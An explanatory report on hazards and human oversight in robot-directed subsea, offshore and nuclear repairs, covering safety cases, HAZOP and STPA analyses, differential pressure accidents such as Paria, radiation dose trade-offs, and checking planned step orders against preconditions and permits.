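# Human oversight and safety cases for autonomous repair robots in underwater, offshore and nuclear work

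## Robots in hazardous work, the people still at risk, and what a safety case is

Repair robots service or mend equipment in places where it is dangerous for people to work: the seabed, offshore oil, gas and wind installations, and the radioactive parts of nuclear plants. Human pilots steer most of them, though software has begun to take over some of the steering. In a robot-directed repair, software called the planner also chooses the next step and assigns it to a machine, to people, or to both. Anyone who wants to run such a repair must first show that it is unlikely to hurt anyone. High-hazard industries usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

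### The machines

The most common underwater repair machine is the remotely operated vehicle (ROV), which a pilot controls, usually through a cable that carries commands down and video back up. ROVs range from three-kilogram cameras that one person can launch by hand to five-tonne hydraulic machines that work 6,000 metres down. *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025), written at the research institute SINTEF for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, describes the usual ROV crew. One pilot works the manipulator arms while another flies the vehicle and keeps the cable from snagging on the structure. An inspector tells them where to look, a technician prepares the tools, and a supervisor keeps the crews from interfering with each other. Havtil's page *Dual purpose technology* lists inspection, cutting,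 lifting, drilling and minor repairs as the daily work of ROVs at Oceaneering, a large subsea contractor.

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) works without a pilot. Most AUVs have no arms and have traditionally mapped the seabed and followed pipelines. Some newer designs can also run under a pilot. Hydrone-R, built by the Italian contractor Saipem, can work either way, with or without a cable.

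Hydrone-R is also a resident robot, one that stays on the seabed for months and recharges at a garage or docking station. Its main advantage is that it can keep working in heavy seas, when a ship cannot safely launch an ROV. At the end of 2025 it supported the commissioning of a well at the Njord field off Norway under waves of up to 12.5 metres, according to Marine Technology Reporter's *Saipem’s Underwater Drone Carries Out Autonomous Survey at Njord Field* (2026). By then it had spent a total of more than 500 days on the seabed. That total includes remotely operated missions, so it measures the robot's endurance and is little evidence of its independence.

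Nuclear sites use robots to keep workers away from radiation. Operators stay outside shielded cells and reach into them with manipulator arms, and small submersible or crawling vehicles inspect and clear the ponds that hold spent fuel and waste. Some of the machinery is closer to a crane than to a robot. The teaching example in *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, is a purpose-built crane that lifts waste out of an old silo. A person operates it from above, and a programmable controller governs its movement.

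Most of this work remains conventional. Thieme and colleagues interviewed nine companies and estimate that 90 to 99% of Norwegian ROV inspection and repair still starts from a crewed vessel. Several of their interviewees regard Norway as the front runner.

### Inspection without a pilot, repair with one

Autonomy is most advanced in inspection. In acceptance tests for the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Saipem's FlatFish AUV inspected structures and pipelines by itself and took wall-thickness and corrosion-protection readings, according to MarineLink's *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*. Hydrone-R has surveyed a coral area at Njord with no cable and no ship overhead. Even in inspection, people still set the task and often watch it. When the oil company Aker BP and the contractor DeepOcean tested an autonomous inspection drone, inspectors planned the missions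 and supervisors followed them from the ship and from shore, according to JPT's *Aker BP and DeepOcean Complete Autonomous Inspection Trials*.

Returning to the dock is not yet routine either. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology ran a small resident AUV for four weeks in total, during which it inspected, docked, recharged and uploaded its data without help. It docked successfully 90% of the time. The team wants 100%, because an untethered vehicle that misses its dock is stranded. New Atlas' *Subaquatic on-call robot guards critical deep-sea infrastructure* reports that the researchers kept a safety tether on the vehicle for that reason.

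Repair is harder, partly because an ROV floats instead of standing on a fixed base like a factory arm. Currents move it, and so does the reaction force when it pulls on something. A valve bolted to the seabed therefore appears to move in the camera view between actions, and a controller that reacts slowly will miss it. *A Switching Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Strategy for Safe Collision Handling* (2026) still describes remote operation, from a ship or from land, as the norm for tasks such as opening and closing valves.

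Much recent progress in repair consists of moving people ashore. In 2026 DeepOcean ran its first intervention led from shore, at Aker BP's Idun Nord field. A control centre in Haugesund managed one work-class ROV while a crew on the vessel operated a second, according to Marine Technology Reporter's *DeepOcean Carries Out First Onshore-Managed Subsea Intervention*. The task, stabilising a well by filling the borehole with gravel, took around 12 hours, compared with an offshore rotation of up to 14 days (Ocean Energy Resources, 2026). In an earlier Oceaneering job, an ROV docked onto a valve with a torque tool and stood ready to turn it during a risky operation nearby. People ashore crewed the ROV around the clock, according to UGcenter's *Subsea Resident ROV Supports Critical Operations*.

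The closest commercial equivalent to autonomous valve work is supervised autonomy, in which the robot carries out each step and a person authorises the next. A robot from the American firm Nauticus Robotics approaches the valve, positions itself and turns it with a gripper or torque tool, following the sequence an ROV pilot would use, but it cannot begin a new step until the operator approves. The company told UST Media that the robot could work without help and that the restriction is for quality and safety. That may be true, but its new electric arm for autonomous intervention was still a three-joint prototype in mid-2026, with load tests just beginning and more capable versions still to come, according to Marine Technology Reporter's *Nauticus Unveils Next-Gen Electric Manipulator for AUVs*. The first paid job for its software on another maker's ROV used station-keeping and navigation,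 which involve no physical contact (Marine Technology Reporter, 2025). Mobility Engineering Technology's *Using Underwater Robotics for Autonomous Deep-Sea Exploration* reports that another developer, RE2, likened its deep-water tests off San Diego to turning a valve, but the comparison is hard to assess because the tasks were naval and secret.

Robots can do more in easier conditions. *Advancing Accessible Underwater Robotics* (2026) describes RAMI 2025, a European student contest where the tasks for AUVs included turning a valve on a purpose-built console by 90 degrees. A German consortium has built MARIOW, a robot that welds under water largely by itself. Cameras at the torch find the joint, and software identifies where the weld starts and ends and plots the path between them. Marine Technology Reporter's *AI Goes Subsea* (2026) shows the robot working in a 20-cubic-metre test basin.

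The most informative open-water figures are for simpler tasks than valve work. In *Embodied at Sea*, Perez-Haiek, Macesanu and colleagues (2026) recorded people driving a small ROV with a gripper, trained neural networks to imitate them, and tested the networks on grasping rods and latching onto ropes, posts and ladders. They graded 508 attempts, nearly all at a wartime wreck and a marina in Malta. Small networks, each trained for one type of task, succeeded 47.9% of the time. A larger general-purpose model succeeded 7.9% of the time, probably because it replanned more slowly and was trained on less underwater data.

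Results from later pool tests look far better, with a best overall score of 93.3%, but that score counts partial successes. In the grasping task, a partial success meant picking up a rod of the wrong colour. The top-scoring model picked up the right rod in 10 of 30 attempts and a wrong one in 19. On a seabed structure with several similar valves, choosing the wrong one could cause an accident.

The sea trials also show why a single success rate can't describe a robot's performance in all conditions. Using the same kind of network, the robot latched onto the marina ladder 63.9% of the time by day and 49.5% at night, and grasped the red rod 42.4% of the time by day and 26.2% at night. Engineers therefore tie any claim about a robot to its operating domain, the conditions in which someone has shown it to work safely, such as depth, current and visibility. If a robot has been shown to work only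 in clear, still water, planners have no evidence that it will work safely in a murky tidal current.

### The people still in danger

In the 1960s, Shell Oil and Hughes Aircraft built Mobot, a 7,000-pound manipulator meant to reduce the industry's reliance on divers at subsea wellheads. It tangled and broke down so often that it became known as "a diver's best friend", because divers sometimes had to retrieve it. JPT's *Oceangoing Robots Show Off Their Potential at OTC* recounts this history before describing the much better machines of 2026. Mobot also illustrates how easy it still is to overlook the workers a robot needs when counting those it replaces.

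Divers remain at risk because some jobs still have to be done by people. Underwater welding depends on a small number of specialists, and when a robot does only part of a repair, divers may have to work next to it.

Deck crews are also at risk, because they have to lower a heavy vehicle over the side of a moving ship and recover it. Resident robots stay on the seabed, so they need fewer launches and recoveries. Oceaneering's *Liberty™ E-ROV System Supports Fully-Remote Subsea IMR Campaign at Åsgard B* reports that an ROV spent 56 days on the seabed at the Åsgard B field, controlled from Stavanger, while the operator replaced a section of pipe. Although this is a supplier's account of its own product, the reduction in launches is clear, because the robot needed a vessel only for deployment and recovery. Uncrewed vessels may reduce crews' exposure further. Offshore Engineer's *ACUA, Forssea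 Complete Remote ROV-USV Trials* (2026) reports that ACUA Ocean and Forssea Robotics have completed trials that pair an ROV with an uncrewed surface vessel for subsea inspections.

Maintainers are easier to overlook. Robots need cleaning, new seals, fresh hydraulic oil and software updates, and even a "permanent" seabed garage has to come up regularly for maintenance. Breakdowns add unplanned work, which can include sending a crew to sea. A robot that loses contact with its control room far from any crewed vessel can hold position or go back to its garage, but if contact does not return, Thieme and colleagues expect a conventional vessel to go out and recover it.

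The largest group at risk is the people on the platform, who may never see the robot. They depend on the valves and pipes below them, and a bad repair can cause a leak or worse. Thieme and colleagues write that poor coordination between shore and platform could cause an accident if a pilot opens the wrong valve or the platform crew does not know that work is going on. Moving the pilots ashore makes both somewhat more likely unless the companies compensate. A pilot in an onshore centre may work on several facilities in one day and confuse them, and the interviewees complained that people without offshore experience do not always understand what their decisions can cause offshore.

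ONR teaches the standard ranking of safety measures, in which eliminating a hazard comes first and protective clothing comes last. A robot that takes a diver's place eliminates the hazard to the diver, but it gives the deck crew another heavy load to lift by crane. Whether the robot reduces the overall risk depends on the job, so someone has to compare the risks in writing before the job begins.

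### Safety cases, ALARP and two styles of regulation

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines a safety case as a logical set of documents that describes the hazards of a facility, the faults and accidents that might occur, and the reasonably practicable measures against them. British nuclear sites must have one by law, and the offshore, rail, chemical and defence industries also use them. A reader should be able to trace each claim through an argument to the evidence. A claim is a statement that must be true for the work to be safe. Evidence is the test result, calculation or record that supports it. The argument, which is the part most easily left out, explains why the evidence is enough for that claim.

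ONR's silo shows how the chain works. Hydrogen can build up in the old waste, and a sudden release might ignite and breach the containment. The top claim is that the operator has reduced this risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This rests on the claim that there are enough independent barriers: passive ventilation prevents pressure from building up, argon makes the atmosphere inert, and a programmable limiter stops the crane's grab from digging craters in the waste. A further claim is that each barrier is good enough for its role. For the limiter, the evidence is an analysis of its source code, independent tests that found no dangerous failure, and a study of how its hardware can fail.

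That is enough because the limiter is the third line of defence. ONR relies mainly on ventilation, which is simple and reliable, and least on the programmable device, the most complex of the three. The same reasoning applies to repair robots: a planner is likely to be the most complex system on the job, so a good safety case will depend as little as possible on the planner being right.

Safety cases can also fail, and ONR uses the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 to show how. Leaking fuel met hot pipework, and all 14 men aboard died. The hazard came from the original design and later modifications, and the aircraft's safety cases had not identified or corrected it. ONR cites several shortcomings from Charles Haddon-Cave's review, including excessive length, too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and documents that nobody keeps up to date. Outdated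 documents are a particular problem for a robot whose software may change between jobs.

In Britain, "safe enough" legally means that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some risks are intolerable whatever the benefit, and others are small enough to be broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A measure is therefore still required if it costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth. As a practical test, ONR says an operator should be able to name the next possible improvement and explain why it is not practicable.

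In practice, few operators work this out in pounds. Most instead show that they follow relevant good practice, meaning the standards and methods the industry already accepts. Little such practice exists for a robot-directed repair with divers in the water, so the operator would have to argue much of the case from first principles.

ALARP belongs to goal-setting regulation, in which the law states the result and the operator chooses and justifies the means, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the means. For example, a prescriptive rule might fix the minimum distance between a diver and a moving robot arm, while a goal-setting rule would require the operator to keep the arm from injuring the diver and to show how. An inspector can check the prescriptive rule by measuring the distance, and a company under commercial pressure will find it hard to argue away. But someone has to write the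 rule first, and rule-writers tend to lag behind the technology. The International Maritime Organization adopted a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and expects the mandatory version to take effect only in 2032, according to Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026).

Norway's offshore rules are goal-setting. They impose functional requirements that apply equally above and below water, and they do not mention ROVs run from shore. An industry standard, NORSOK U-102, partly fills this gap. Under it, a shore control room should be fully capable of controlling the vehicle, and there should be procedures in case communication fails. A new kind of robot can therefore be used without a new law, but its safety depends heavily on the quality of the operator's argument and on a regulator with the time and skill to find its flaws.

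### A seabed repair in ten steps

A hypothetical job makes these ideas easier to test. An actuator, the powered unit that opens and closes a valve, has failed on a seabed pipeline. Assume a depth of 100 metres, an actuator weighing 300 kilograms, and a seal beneath it that only a diver's hands can fit. The planner issues these steps to a work-class robot and to two divers:

1. Survey the site.
2. Close the valves on both sides of the failed unit.
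3. Vent the line between them and prove that it holds no pressure.
4. Lock the valves.
5. Remove the failed actuator (robot).
6. Move clear and hold still (robot).
7. Enter the work area and fit the seal (divers).
8. Leave the work area (divers).
9. Fit the new actuator (robot).
10. Test the repair under pressure.

Steps 2 to 4, which make up the isolation, cut the equipment off from its source of energy and prove that it is cut off. A diving supervisor on the vessel is in charge of the divers. A robot supervisor in a control room ashore can stop the robot.

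Current machines are ready for some of these steps. An AUV could do the survey, and commercial software already helps an ROV to hold its position, as step 6 requires. Åsgard B is a partial precedent for the isolation and the final test. The ROV there monitored isolation tools and looked for leaks during testing, while an isolation specialist followed from Stavanger. Turning the valves is routine for a pilot and possible under supervised autonomy. It is less clear that machines are ready for steps 5 and 9, because none of the autonomous trials described above involved lifting a heavy actuator off a valve and putting a new one in its place, and in this job divers are due to arrive between the two lifts.

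## How a repair robot can hurt people

In step 7 of the example job, two divers go to a valve that a work-class robot has just left and will soon return to. The robot's arm is the obvious danger, but the pipe may be worse, because the planner can make it deadly hours before they arrive, while the robot is working alone.

*A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture* (Yang, Utne and Thieme, 2018) defines a hazard as a property, situation or state that must exist before a harmful event can happen. It compares three ways of running a small inspection ROV in a fish farm. A pilot steering by joystick tends to make steering errors during long, repetitive work and to manage the tether badly. When software holds the ROV's position, the pilot can enter a wrong waypoint, or take over too early or too late. When the ROV follows the net by itself, flaws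 in its route planning are also a hazard, and the pilot may not notice or diagnose a problem in time. Currents and poor visibility are a threat in all three modes.

A hazard list for a piloted ROV is therefore incomplete once planning software controls the same vehicle. Moving the vehicle to another site also requires a new list, since the pipes, currents and people there are different.

### Divers and ROVs in the same water

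The diving industry has had written guidance on working alongside ROVs since 1992. The current version, *Remotely Operated Vehicle Intervention During Diving Operations* (2020), comes from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), the trade body for offshore contractors. It lists twelve key hazards. A moving ROV can strike a diver, a large one can trap or crush a diver, and its arms and thrusters can cause injuries. Its tether can snag a diver's umbilical, the bundle of hoses and cables that supplies breathing gas. The ROV can also foul the diving bell, which carries divers to and from the worksite, or block their way back to it. It can stir up silt until nobody can see, damage divers' eyesight with its lights, expose them to loud noise, or break a structure or pipe beside them. Faulty insulation can electrocute them, which is the only listed hazard attributed to a fault in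 the ROV. The list also includes using an ROV to carry a diver, which IMCA calls unacceptable.

For normal operations, IMCA recommends that divers stay at least 4 metres from an active work-class ROV, subject to visibility. Before a diver enters the worksite, the crew should know where the vehicle is, and it should be stationary. The diver should move clear before the vehicle moves again. Steps 6 to 9 of the example follow this pattern.

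Four metres is a thin margin because an ROV that loses thrust in an assumed current of half a metre per second drifts that far in eight seconds. IMCA tells pilots to plan for a loss of propulsion and prefers them to observe from down-current, so that a disabled ROV will drift away from the divers. It also advises against switching off an ROV that is entangled with a diver.

Cables can also tangle when the ROV keeps its distance from the diver. IMCA warns that a current, or the diver's own movements, can wrap the ROV's tether around the diver's umbilical while the ROV stays still. The ROV's next move can then injure a diver who seems to be well away from it. A planner that checks only the distance between robot and diver would allow that move.

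If communications fail, someone must call a stop, and work resumes only after the crew has fixed the problem. IMCA asks for dedicated hard-wired voice lines between the key control stations, a backup system, and a screen that shows the diving supervisor what the ROV pilot sees. In the example the robot supervisor sits ashore, so part of the voice line would have to run over a satellite or seabed fibre link, and the operator would have to show that this link is dependable enough. The planner should also treat a loss of contact as an order to stop, because a spoken order could not get through.

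The diving supervisor has authority over the ROV supervisor and pilot whenever divers and ROVs are in the water together. The diving supervisor coordinates all movements of the divers and the ROV, and is the only person who can order a dive to start. Under this guidance, the planner can only propose step 7 to the diving supervisor, who decides whether to give the order. The same applies to the robot's return in step 9.

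IMCA wrote this guidance for human pilots. For example, it advises against trainees flying work-class ROVs near divers, but sets no equivalent experience requirement for planning software. The guidance has hardly changed since 2020. IMCA lists minor amendments to the section on ROV configuration in April 2021 and a quality check in December 2023 that did not change the content.

### A guideword study of step 7

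General guidance gives an operator a starting list of hazards. To find what the list is missing, engineers often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that the British company ICI developed for chemical plants in the 1960s. A team that includes people who do the work goes through the job one step at a time and writes down what should happen. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "early", to suggest ways the step could depart from the plan. For every plausible departure, the team asks what could cause it, who could get hurt and what protection exists.

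The intention of step 7 might read: "Two divers enter the work area and fit the seal while the robot holds still at least 4 metres away." A study could produce these entries:

| Guideword | Departure from the plan | Possible harm | Protection to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The divers never receive the instruction | They wait in cold water and the job overruns | A limit on waiting time |
| More | The divers take longer than planned | The planner starts step 9 while they are still at the valve | The diving supervisor confirms that both are clear |
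| As well as | The robot moves while they work | The arm or frame strikes a diver | A device, separate from the planner, that blocks movement |
| Part of | One diver leaves and the other stays | The planner counts the area as empty | A separate report for each diver |
| Other than | The divers go to a similar valve nearby | They open equipment under pressure | Physical marking of the right valve |
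| Early | The divers enter before the robot has stopped | Collision or entanglement | The diving supervisor sees the robot at rest |
| Late | The divers enter long after the isolation | Someone has since reopened a valve | A fresh check just before entry |

IMCA's guidance already covers the "early" and "as well as" entries. "Other than" deserves more attention than a team used to human pilots might give it. Pool tests by Perez-Haiek and colleagues showed that a network can grasp well and still choose the wrong object. If the robot takes the actuator off the wrong valve, divers who follow it may also go to the wrong valve.

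HAZOP is good at finding departures from a plan, but if the intended action is itself dangerous, a team can work through every guideword without finding the danger.

### A control-based study of the same step

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, begins by identifying who controls what. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), older methods try to predict accidents from failures of single components, while STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that work correctly.

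The analysts first name the harm they want to prevent and draw the system as controllers, the things they control and the feedback they receive. In step 7 the planner proposes the entry, the diving supervisor orders it, and the divers report back by voice. The robot supervisor can stop the robot and sees its position on a screen. The platform crew controls the valves and therefore the pressure in the line. The diagram already shows that the platform crew can change conditions at the valve without the diving supervisor hearing about it, unless someone adds a link between them.

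Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- **Missing.** Failing to tell the divers to enter is mostly harmless. Failing to tell them to leave before the robot returns could kill them.
- **Given in the wrong conditions.** The robot is drifting, its tether lies across an umbilical, or the pressure in the line differs from the pressure of the sea.
- **Given at the wrong time.** The order comes before the robot has stopped or after the isolation has lapsed.
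- **In force for the wrong length of time.** The planner allows 40 minutes for the seal and treats the step as over when the time is up.

The analysts then work out why a controller might give such a command. A slow link might delay a position report, leading the planner to propose the entry while the robot is still moving. The analysts then write a testable rule that the planner may propose entry only if the latest position report is less than, say, two seconds old.

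*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) applies the method to an uncrewed underwater vehicle that changes its own settings. Starting from three hazards, the analysis found 45 unsafe control actions. In one, a sensor's measurement rate changes and the software then proposes a speed too high for the sensors. The count cannot show how many unsafe actions the analysts missed. The study mainly tested whether the method could be applied, and its discussion of effectiveness is preliminary.

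STPA also suits jobs supervised from shore. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites a literature review by Zhou and colleagues that found STPA was the only method applied with explicit attention to communication between an automated vessel and its remote control centre. This is partly because few people have studied such links.

A near miss on a 60-metre sailing vessel shows how these interactions can endanger people even when the engines work properly. The master had told the engineer to test the propulsion. The engineer came back from shore, did not notice the flag warning that a diver was down, and ran the test as instructed. A propeller began turning about 25 metres from the diver, who could not swim away because a line tied him to the deck. *Diving SOPs not followed*, a report from CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for mariners, attributes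 the near miss to poor communication, as nobody had given the engineer the diving permit.

### Pressure difference

The planner in the example could make the same kind of mistake. Step 3 vents the line and confirms that it holds no pressure, but an ordinary gauge reads zero at surface air pressure, about 1 bar. At a depth of 100 metres, the water pressure is about 11 bar. Suppose a diver has to pull out the old seal, which still closes a 10-centimetre-wide opening into the line. The 10 bar difference pushes the seal inward with a force of about 7,900 newtons, roughly the weight of 800 kilograms. If the seal gives way, the water will drive anything in front of the opening against it, including a hand or an arm.

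In this case the valves are shut, the gauge is accurate, the robot is still and the divers are at the right valve. The hazard exists because step 3 worked as intended. What happens next depends largely on what is in the line. If it is full of liquid, a little water flows in and the pressures equalise almost at once, but if it is full of gas, water keeps pouring in until the gas has shrunk to about an eleventh of its original volume.

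IMCA's *Identification of differential pressures subsea during diving operations* gives a similar example. A platform crew pressurises a pipeline to 10 bar gauge, or 11 bar absolute. The pipe is then 10 bar above its surroundings at the platform, but 5 bar below them at its far end, where a diver is working 150 metres down. The platform worker is at risk of a blast outward, while the diver is at risk of being pulled inward. IMCA therefore wants procedures and permits to state pressures clearly and objectively. A planner should store the absolute pressure inside the line and outside it at the diver's depth, since "no pressure" is ambiguous.

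Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns that differential pressure hazards exist at virtually all depths and that a submerged diver can rarely detect one in time. HSE's *Differential pressure hazards in diving* reviews 66 incidents. In an example on the website of MCDOA, an association of British naval diving officers, divers at 30 metres damaged a valve on a pipeline that contained gas at atmospheric pressure. The inrush pulled one diver's arm into the hole. A robot that knocks a valve while divers are nearby could cause a similar inrush.

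Automation can also hide the source of the suction. The Energy Institute, a professional body, describes a near miss in which suction drew a diver's umbilical into a seawater intake. The project team did not know the site had an automated debris removal system, so they had no process for isolating it.

A HAZOP team would find the problem in step 7 by applying "reverse" to the flow through the opening. The problem doesn't appear in the table above because the guidewords there are applied to the divers' movements. STPA is better at prompting the right question, because analysts consider when an order to enter would be unsafe even if everyone carried it out correctly, but someone on the team still has to know that a vented pipe can pull a diver in.

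### How earlier steps set the trap at Paria

On 25 February 2022, suction pulled five divers into a 30-inch pipeline they were repairing at Pointe-a-Pierre in Trinidad. Christopher Boodram escaped after nearly four hours, and the other four died, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Paria tragedy survivor, families get $1m* (2026). Paria Fuel Trading Company ran the site, and the divers worked for its contractor, LMCS.

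The government appointed a Commission of Enquiry, whose report reached parliament in January 2024. Prior Beharry of AZP News reports that the Commission adopted the explanation of the engineer Zaid Khan. Khan found that both companies had failed to recognise the dangerous pressure difference that their way of removing oil from the line would create.

The repair needed only a modest gap between the oil and the divers' work site. Khan told the Commission that removing 40 to 60 barrels would have been enough, Kevon Felmine reported for the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. LMCS's written method called for pumping out about 300, already enough to leave a dangerous void. LMCS then switched from pumping to blowing the oil out with compressed air from Berth 5, another point on the line. Khan's firm, In-Corr-Tech, investigated for the country's safety agency and found no updated safety analysis for the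 change and no reason for it, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *OSHA-contracted report*.

Compressed air at Berth 5 held up the oil at Berth 6, where the divers were to work, so the oil level there was misleading. Khan estimated that the line was about 80% empty. Workers put an inflatable plug into the pipe against the surface of the oil, then placed a habitat, a pressurised dry chamber, around the pipe for the divers. Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Commission of Enquiry* quotes the finding that the gas-filled void was the precondition, and that installing and pressurising the habitat created the latent hazard.

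On the day of the accident, another team opened a flange at Berth 5 for a test. This released some of the trapped pressure, the oil at Berth 6 dropped, and a vacuum formed under the plug. When the divers removed the plug, the vacuum pulled it in, followed by water, equipment and the men.

In-Corr-Tech did not think that the plug, the hoses or the crane had contributed to the accident. Paria is still a less clear example than the hypothetical vented line, because the pipe was emptier than either company intended. The hazard was missing from the job safety analysis, the risk assessment, the dive plan and the permit to work. The notes of that day's safety meeting covered Covid protocols, weather and slips, but included no discussion of removing the plug.

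The Commission thought an independent expert should have overseen the clearing of the line, according to Trinidad and Tobago Newsday's *Paria report hits neglect of victims' families*. The technician who oversaw the site that day had been in the job for six months and had missed the safety meeting. The Commission also condemned Paria's failure to organise a rescue and recommended that prosecutors consider a corporate manslaughter charge.

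A planner that recorded "oil removed" as a completed step would also have sent the divers in. To do better, it would have to record how the crew removed the oil, what that left throughout the line, including the parts its robot never visits, and what work other teams were doing on the same pipe. At Paria, it would also have needed a second measurement to expose the false level. Khan said that LMCS could have measured the oil at both berths.

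The accident is also relevant to planners that can change the plan as conditions change, an ability developers might present as a strength. IMCA wants a revised risk assessment after any change in circumstances and strongly advises against ad hoc changes to the dive plan while divers and ROVs are working together. At Paria, people replaced one way of emptying a pipe with another, and the change made a later step lethal. A planner could make such a change in seconds, so someone has to reassess the later steps before the work continues.

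### Radiation, contamination and stranded robots

In nuclear work, people usually stay outside the area where the robot operates, so it is less likely to hit them. The main hazard is radiation. Dose, measured in sieverts, expresses how much harm radiation is likely to do to the body. British law limits most adult radiation workers to 20 millisieverts a year and requires employers to keep doses as far below that as is reasonably practicable. A worker's external dose is the dose rate where they work multiplied by the time they spend there. Employers therefore reduce it by shortening the job, moving people further from the source or putting shielding in between, all of which a robot can do.

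Contamination is radioactive material where it should not be, such as dust on a glove or particles in the air. Unlike a shielded source, inhaled radioactive dust continues to expose a person to radiation after they walk away. Robots collect contamination in their joints, tracks and cables, and the technicians who clean and repair them can be exposed to it even if they never go near the original source.

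Both nuclear and subsea robots can hurt people by dropping loads. A falling waste container can crush someone, split open and release its contents, or damage the structure that shields people from the rest of the waste. The water in a storage pond is part of the shielding, so a load that breaks the pond's lining can let water out and raise the dose rate for everyone nearby. On the seabed, the 300-kilogram actuator could fall on a diver or break a pipe. IMCA also treats an ROV as a suspended load during launch and recovery.

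If a robot gets stuck, freeing it can expose workers to more radiation than the robot was meant to spare them. Suppose an inspection takes one worker 12 minutes in a room where the dose rate is 10 millisieverts an hour, so the worker receives 2 millisieverts. If a robot does the inspection instead, the technician who cleans it afterwards receives 0.5 millisieverts. But if the robot gets stuck, two workers have to spend half an hour freeing it, and they receive 5 millisieverts each, or 10 in total. On these assumed figures, the robot reduces the total dose only if it gets stuck on fewer than 15% of its trips.

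The average also doesn't show who receives the dose. Each rescuer receives a quarter of the annual limit in one visit, and may have to go in at short notice with less preparation than the original inspector would have had. The operator can avoid that dose by leaving the robot behind. TEPCO did this in 2015, when it cut the cable of a robot that had got stuck inside a damaged reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. But an abandoned robot may block the route for the next one, so an operator should decide before the first trip whether anyone would go in to retrieve a stuck robot.

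## Putting the steps of a repair in a safe order

The divers at Paria went to work on a pipe that earlier steps had emptied too far. A planner could cause the same kind of accident by putting the steps in the wrong order, or by keeping to an order that was safe until conditions changed. Software can catch some of these errors before anyone enters the water, but someone must first write the procedure in a form it can check.

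### Writing a step so that a machine can check it

Procedures written for people leave out steps and checks that the reader is expected to know. "Vent the line", for example, leaves out that the valves must be shut first and that work must stop if one of them starts to leak. A procedure for a machine has to state, for each step, the conditions that must hold before it starts (its preconditions), what it changes (its effects), what must stay true during the step, and how to back out if it fails partway through. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson used preconditions and effects in 1971 to plan the movements of Shakey, an early mobile robot, and much planning software still uses some version of them.

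Steps 2 to 7 of the seabed job might look like this. A and B are the valves on either side of the failed unit, and all the entries are assumptions.

| Step | Must hold before | Must stay true during | Effect | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Close A and B | The survey has identified both valves; the platform crew has stopped the flow | Nobody else operates A or B | A and B closed | Reopen them |
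| 3. Equalise the line and prove it | A and B closed | A and B stay closed | Measured pressure difference at the seal is zero | Close the vent and treat the line as dangerous |
| 4. Lock A and B | A and B closed | Neither valve moves | Neither valve can move, even if power fails | Unlock on the platform supervisor's order |
| 5. Remove the actuator (robot) | Zero difference proved; A and B locked; divers outside the work area | Divers stay outside; current within the robot's limit | Actuator off | Set the load down at an agreed spot |
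| 6. Move clear and hold still (robot) | Robot carries no load; tether is free | Divers stay outside | Robot at rest at least 4 metres away | Stop and report |
| 7. Enter and fit the seal (divers) | Zero difference proved; A and B locked; actuator off; robot at rest; diving supervisor's order | All of these | New seal in place | Leave at once, whatever the state of the seal |

The condition in step 3 is now zero pressure difference between the line and the sea, instead of "no pressure", because a vented line can pull a diver in. The crew would equalize the pressure by venting the line and then letting water in.

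A short program can check such a plan. It keeps a record of what is known, goes through the steps in order, and rejects the plan if a step needs something the record does not contain. Otherwise, it adds the step's effects to the record and moves to the next step.

Suppose the venting is slow and the weather is getting worse, so the planner leaves step 3 until last and proposes the order 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 3. After steps 1, 2 and 4, the record shows that both valves are closed and locked but the pressure difference is unknown. Step 5 requires proof that the difference is zero, so the checker rejects the plan there. If the author had forgotten that condition in step 5, the checker would still have rejected the plan at step 7, before the divers entered. Repeating a condition takes almost no effort and makes it less likely that one omission will kill someone.

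The pressure difference has to start as "unknown". If a programmer had set it to zero by default, the checker would have approved the same plan.

The checker works the same way whether the planner ordered the steps using a systematic search or a large language model. It is far simpler than the planner, and engineers can read its conditions line by line, so a safety case can rely more on the checker and less on the planner. But the checker accounts only for the listed effects of each step. Blowing the oil out of the pipe at Paria left a large gas-filled space, which a checker would have missed unless someone had listed that effect.

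### Permits, locks and hold points

Industry enforced the order of dangerous work long before automated planners existed. Its main tool is the permit to work, a document that authorises named people to do a specified job at a specified place and time, with specified precautions. Work on a pressurised system also needs an isolation plan, which lists every valve to close, vent to open and test to make.

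The most detailed public account of how to do this offshore is Norwegian Oil and Gas' *Best practice for isolation when working on hydrocarbon equipment* (2013). The industry association wrote it after finding that a substantial share of Norway's offshore hydrocarbon leaks was connected with such work. One person prepares the isolation plan, and another competent person, who must normally work in the field rather than an office, verifies it. The crew then closes the valves, signs for each point on the plan, and hangs numbered labels on the equipment. They test each barrier in the direction the pressure would act. Finally, someone shows the worker that the equipment holds no energy, for example by opening a valve or trying to start a disconnected pump.

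Planning software could draw up such a plan, but under these rules it could not verify its own work. Running a second copy of the software would add little, because both copies would start from the same drawing. Norwegian Oil and Gas warn that a wrong equipment tag can defeat otherwise independent barriers, which makes it a common-cause failure. They want whoever prepares the plan to check that the plant matches the drawing, and in complex plants to do this by going to look. They also want crews to verify an old plan again whenever they reuse it. This matters more with software, because it can reuse an old plan instantly.

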